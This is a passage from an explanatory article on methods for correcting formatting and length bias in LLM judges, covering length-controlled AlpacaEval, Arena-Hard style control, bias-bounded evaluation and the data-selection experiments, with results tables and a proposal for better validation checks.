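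|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

Reasoning before giving a verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points, far more than chance would explain. The gains of 3 to 4 points for three other judges could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did not change, even though its preference for markdown seems to have weakened, so a weaker markdown preference does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. Reasoning may have helped Claude in ways unrelated to formatting, since LLMBar's distractions are not specifically markdown.

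The combined method also performed differently on the two benchmarks. It did best on MT-Bench for four of the five judges, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Ties explain at least part of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a method that produces more ties can match them more often. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as a mistake.

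### Adjusting the scores with a regression

Regression leaves the answers and the judge alone and adjusts the verdicts afterwards. Dubois and colleagues used it to correct AlpacaEval for length. They ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. First they fit this equation to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

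The subscripts m and b stand for the model and the baseline, and the θ terms measure their general strength. φ measures how much this model gains from writing more than the baseline. Because tanh flattens out, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term adjusts for the instruction, where γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline and the ψ terms measure how much that difficulty affects each model.

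The corrected score is the predicted chance of winning, averaged over all 805 instructions, with the length difference set to zero so that the middle term disappears. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the model with the baseline still turns a score of 64% into 36%.

A developer might try to exploit the correction by truncating a model's bad answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length, and the model's corrected score would rise. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model before attributing them to length.

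#### Does it resist padding?

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates with the two instructions:

| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
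| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, which could gain 41 points by giving more detail before it and only 10 after, and for Mixtral. But Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points, down from 15, and the gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly. Some gain should remain if the detailed answers were better, so the table doesn't show whether the correction was incomplete.

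Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models, though the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers call the Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also focus on surface features. They had originally left length out of AlpacaEval's controls because people also favored longer answers.

#### From length to markdown

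The published correction has no term for formatting, though Dubois and colleagues mention lists as another feature that judges may wrongly reward. An evaluator could easily add one, such as the difference in the number of headings, which would work the same way as the difference in length.

Arena-Hard's style control similarly applies Arena's style regression to the judge's verdicts instead of human votes, adjusting for headings, lists and bold text as well as length. This assumes that the regression can separate the effect of formatting from the strength of the models that use it. Since every model on Arena-Hard faces the same baseline, the regression has to estimate the effect of formatting from prompts where a model uses more or less of it than usual. The model may also understand those prompts better or worse than others, so the estimate could still include the effect of understanding.

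A high correlation between Arena-Hard's corrected ranking and Arena's would not rule this out. It would be even less informative if both rankings used style control, because the same mistake could affect both.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

A newer method tries to limit how much any measured bias can affect a score, without working out which answers it helped. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, describe these steps:

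1. Have the judge score a set of answers.
2. Have a model write variants of the answers with the same meaning but different formatting or phrasing, and have the judge score those.
3. Calculate the typical change in score, Δ. This is the square root of the average squared change.
4. Shrink all the scores towards a central value, so that a difference of 1 becomes a smaller difference, α.
5. Add a small amount of random noise.

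The evaluator chooses a tolerance τ and a failure rate δ. The guarantee is that a random variant of the kind in step 2 will move the scores by more than τ with a probability of at most δ. For this, the shrinkage has to satisfy:

α × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 14.1, so α × Δ must be below about 0.035. If the variants typically move the scores by 0.5, α must be below 0.07. A one-point gap between two answers then shrinks to less than a tenth of a point.

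Feuer and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard with four judges. With QwQ-32B as the judge, the ranking corrected for formatting had a correlation of 81% with the original. Across all the judges and types of bias they tested, the correlation ranged from 61% to 99%. They take high correlations as a sign that the method preserves real information.

But the original ranking contains the bias, so agreeing with it is not evidence of accuracy. Shrinking every score by the same factor also keeps the models in the same order. If bold text had lifted model A above model B, A would still be ahead, by a smaller margin. The noise can change the order, but only at random, and the guarantee would hold with much less noise. The method is therefore more useful for judging how far to trust small differences than for finding the ranking a fair judge would give.

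The shrinkage also affects differences that are probably real. The paper cites opt-125m's near-zero score as an example of false confidence caused by bias. That model is tiny and dates from 2022, so its answers were probably worse in almost every comparison.

The variants could differ in wording as well as layout, so Δ does not measure markdown bias. To measure it, an evaluator could use stripped answers as the variants in step 2. Feuer and colleagues claim only that the corrected scores are less sensitive to the biases measured, not that they are accurate.

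### An adjustment that hardly mattered

Correcting for formatting does not always change the result. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose training data with an LLM judge. "Format" here means the form of the judge's score, such as a yes or no, a mark out of 5 or a mark out of 100. They trained some small models on answers that a judge had rated highly and others on answers picked at random, then had four other judges compare the results.

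Models trained on the selected data did better. When the researchers kept half the prompts, the models' win rates were 2.6 to 11 points higher, depending on the judge and the kind of score. To check whether the judges were just rewarding longer or more formatted answers, the researchers added two terms to a regression, one for relative length and one for whether the answer contained a heading, list, bold text or code block. This changed the win-rate differences by at most 1.3 points. With other definitions of markdown, the largest change was between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

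Even the largest change left most of the advantage in place. It reduced the difference from 9.3 points to 8.0 for one kind of score, and by a fifth, from 6.4 to 5.1, for another. Gondara and colleagues conclude that length and markdown do not explain the gains.

The result is consistent with the four judges favoring markdown, because the models used it at similar rates and there was little to correct. Those trained on selected data used markdown in 38% to 46% of their answers, and those trained on random data in 36% to 40%. With a gap of at most ten points, a judge that gave markdown answers a 13-point advantage would shift the average win rate by only 1.3 points.

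The markdown term also treats an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with ten headings, although counting the elements instead made little difference. The researchers describe the adjustment as a sensitivity check and do not claim that it isolates the effect of markdown. It is still an easy and useful check for anyone comparing models with similar writing habits.

### What can count as an independent check

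Agreement with human votes shows whether a judge's preferences match those of voters. If AlpacaEval's judge favored length more than Arena's voters did, correcting for length should bring the rankings closer, as it seems to have done. But if voters and judges give equal credit for bold text that helps nobody, removing that credit from the judge's scores would make them a more accurate measure of quality and lower their agreement with the votes.

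In Soumik's results, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 points, the largest gain in the study, but Claude's preference for markdown was slightly stronger than before. An evaluator who checked only agreement with human votes might have thought the method had corrected the bias.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem but cover a narrower range of tasks. About 85% of SOS-Bench's questions are about safety, and only 740 are about following instructions. None of the benchmark's questions test whether an explanation is easy to follow, which is where headings and lists are most likely to help.

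Most of these corrections have little evidence from tests with known answers. Soumik tested reasoning first on LLMBar and found one clear gain. In the Compar:IA comparisons, controlling for formatting in a regression on human votes brought no clear improvement. Zhang and colleagues' repaired reward model kept its accuracy, but the test lacked the pairs where formatting might have mattered most. The tests of length-controlled AlpacaEval instead used padding and human votes, and the test of bias-bounded evaluation used the judge's own original ranking.

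A better check would measure both accuracy and usefulness. Researchers could collect ordinary answers from several models, have experts mark the factual errors, and have other people use each answer to complete a task or answer questions about its content. They could then see whether the raw or the corrected verdicts more often favoured the answer with fewer errors, and do the same for the answer that helped readers more. If stripping the formatting made the verdicts agree more with accuracy but less with usefulness, evaluators would know that the correction involves a trade-off between the two.
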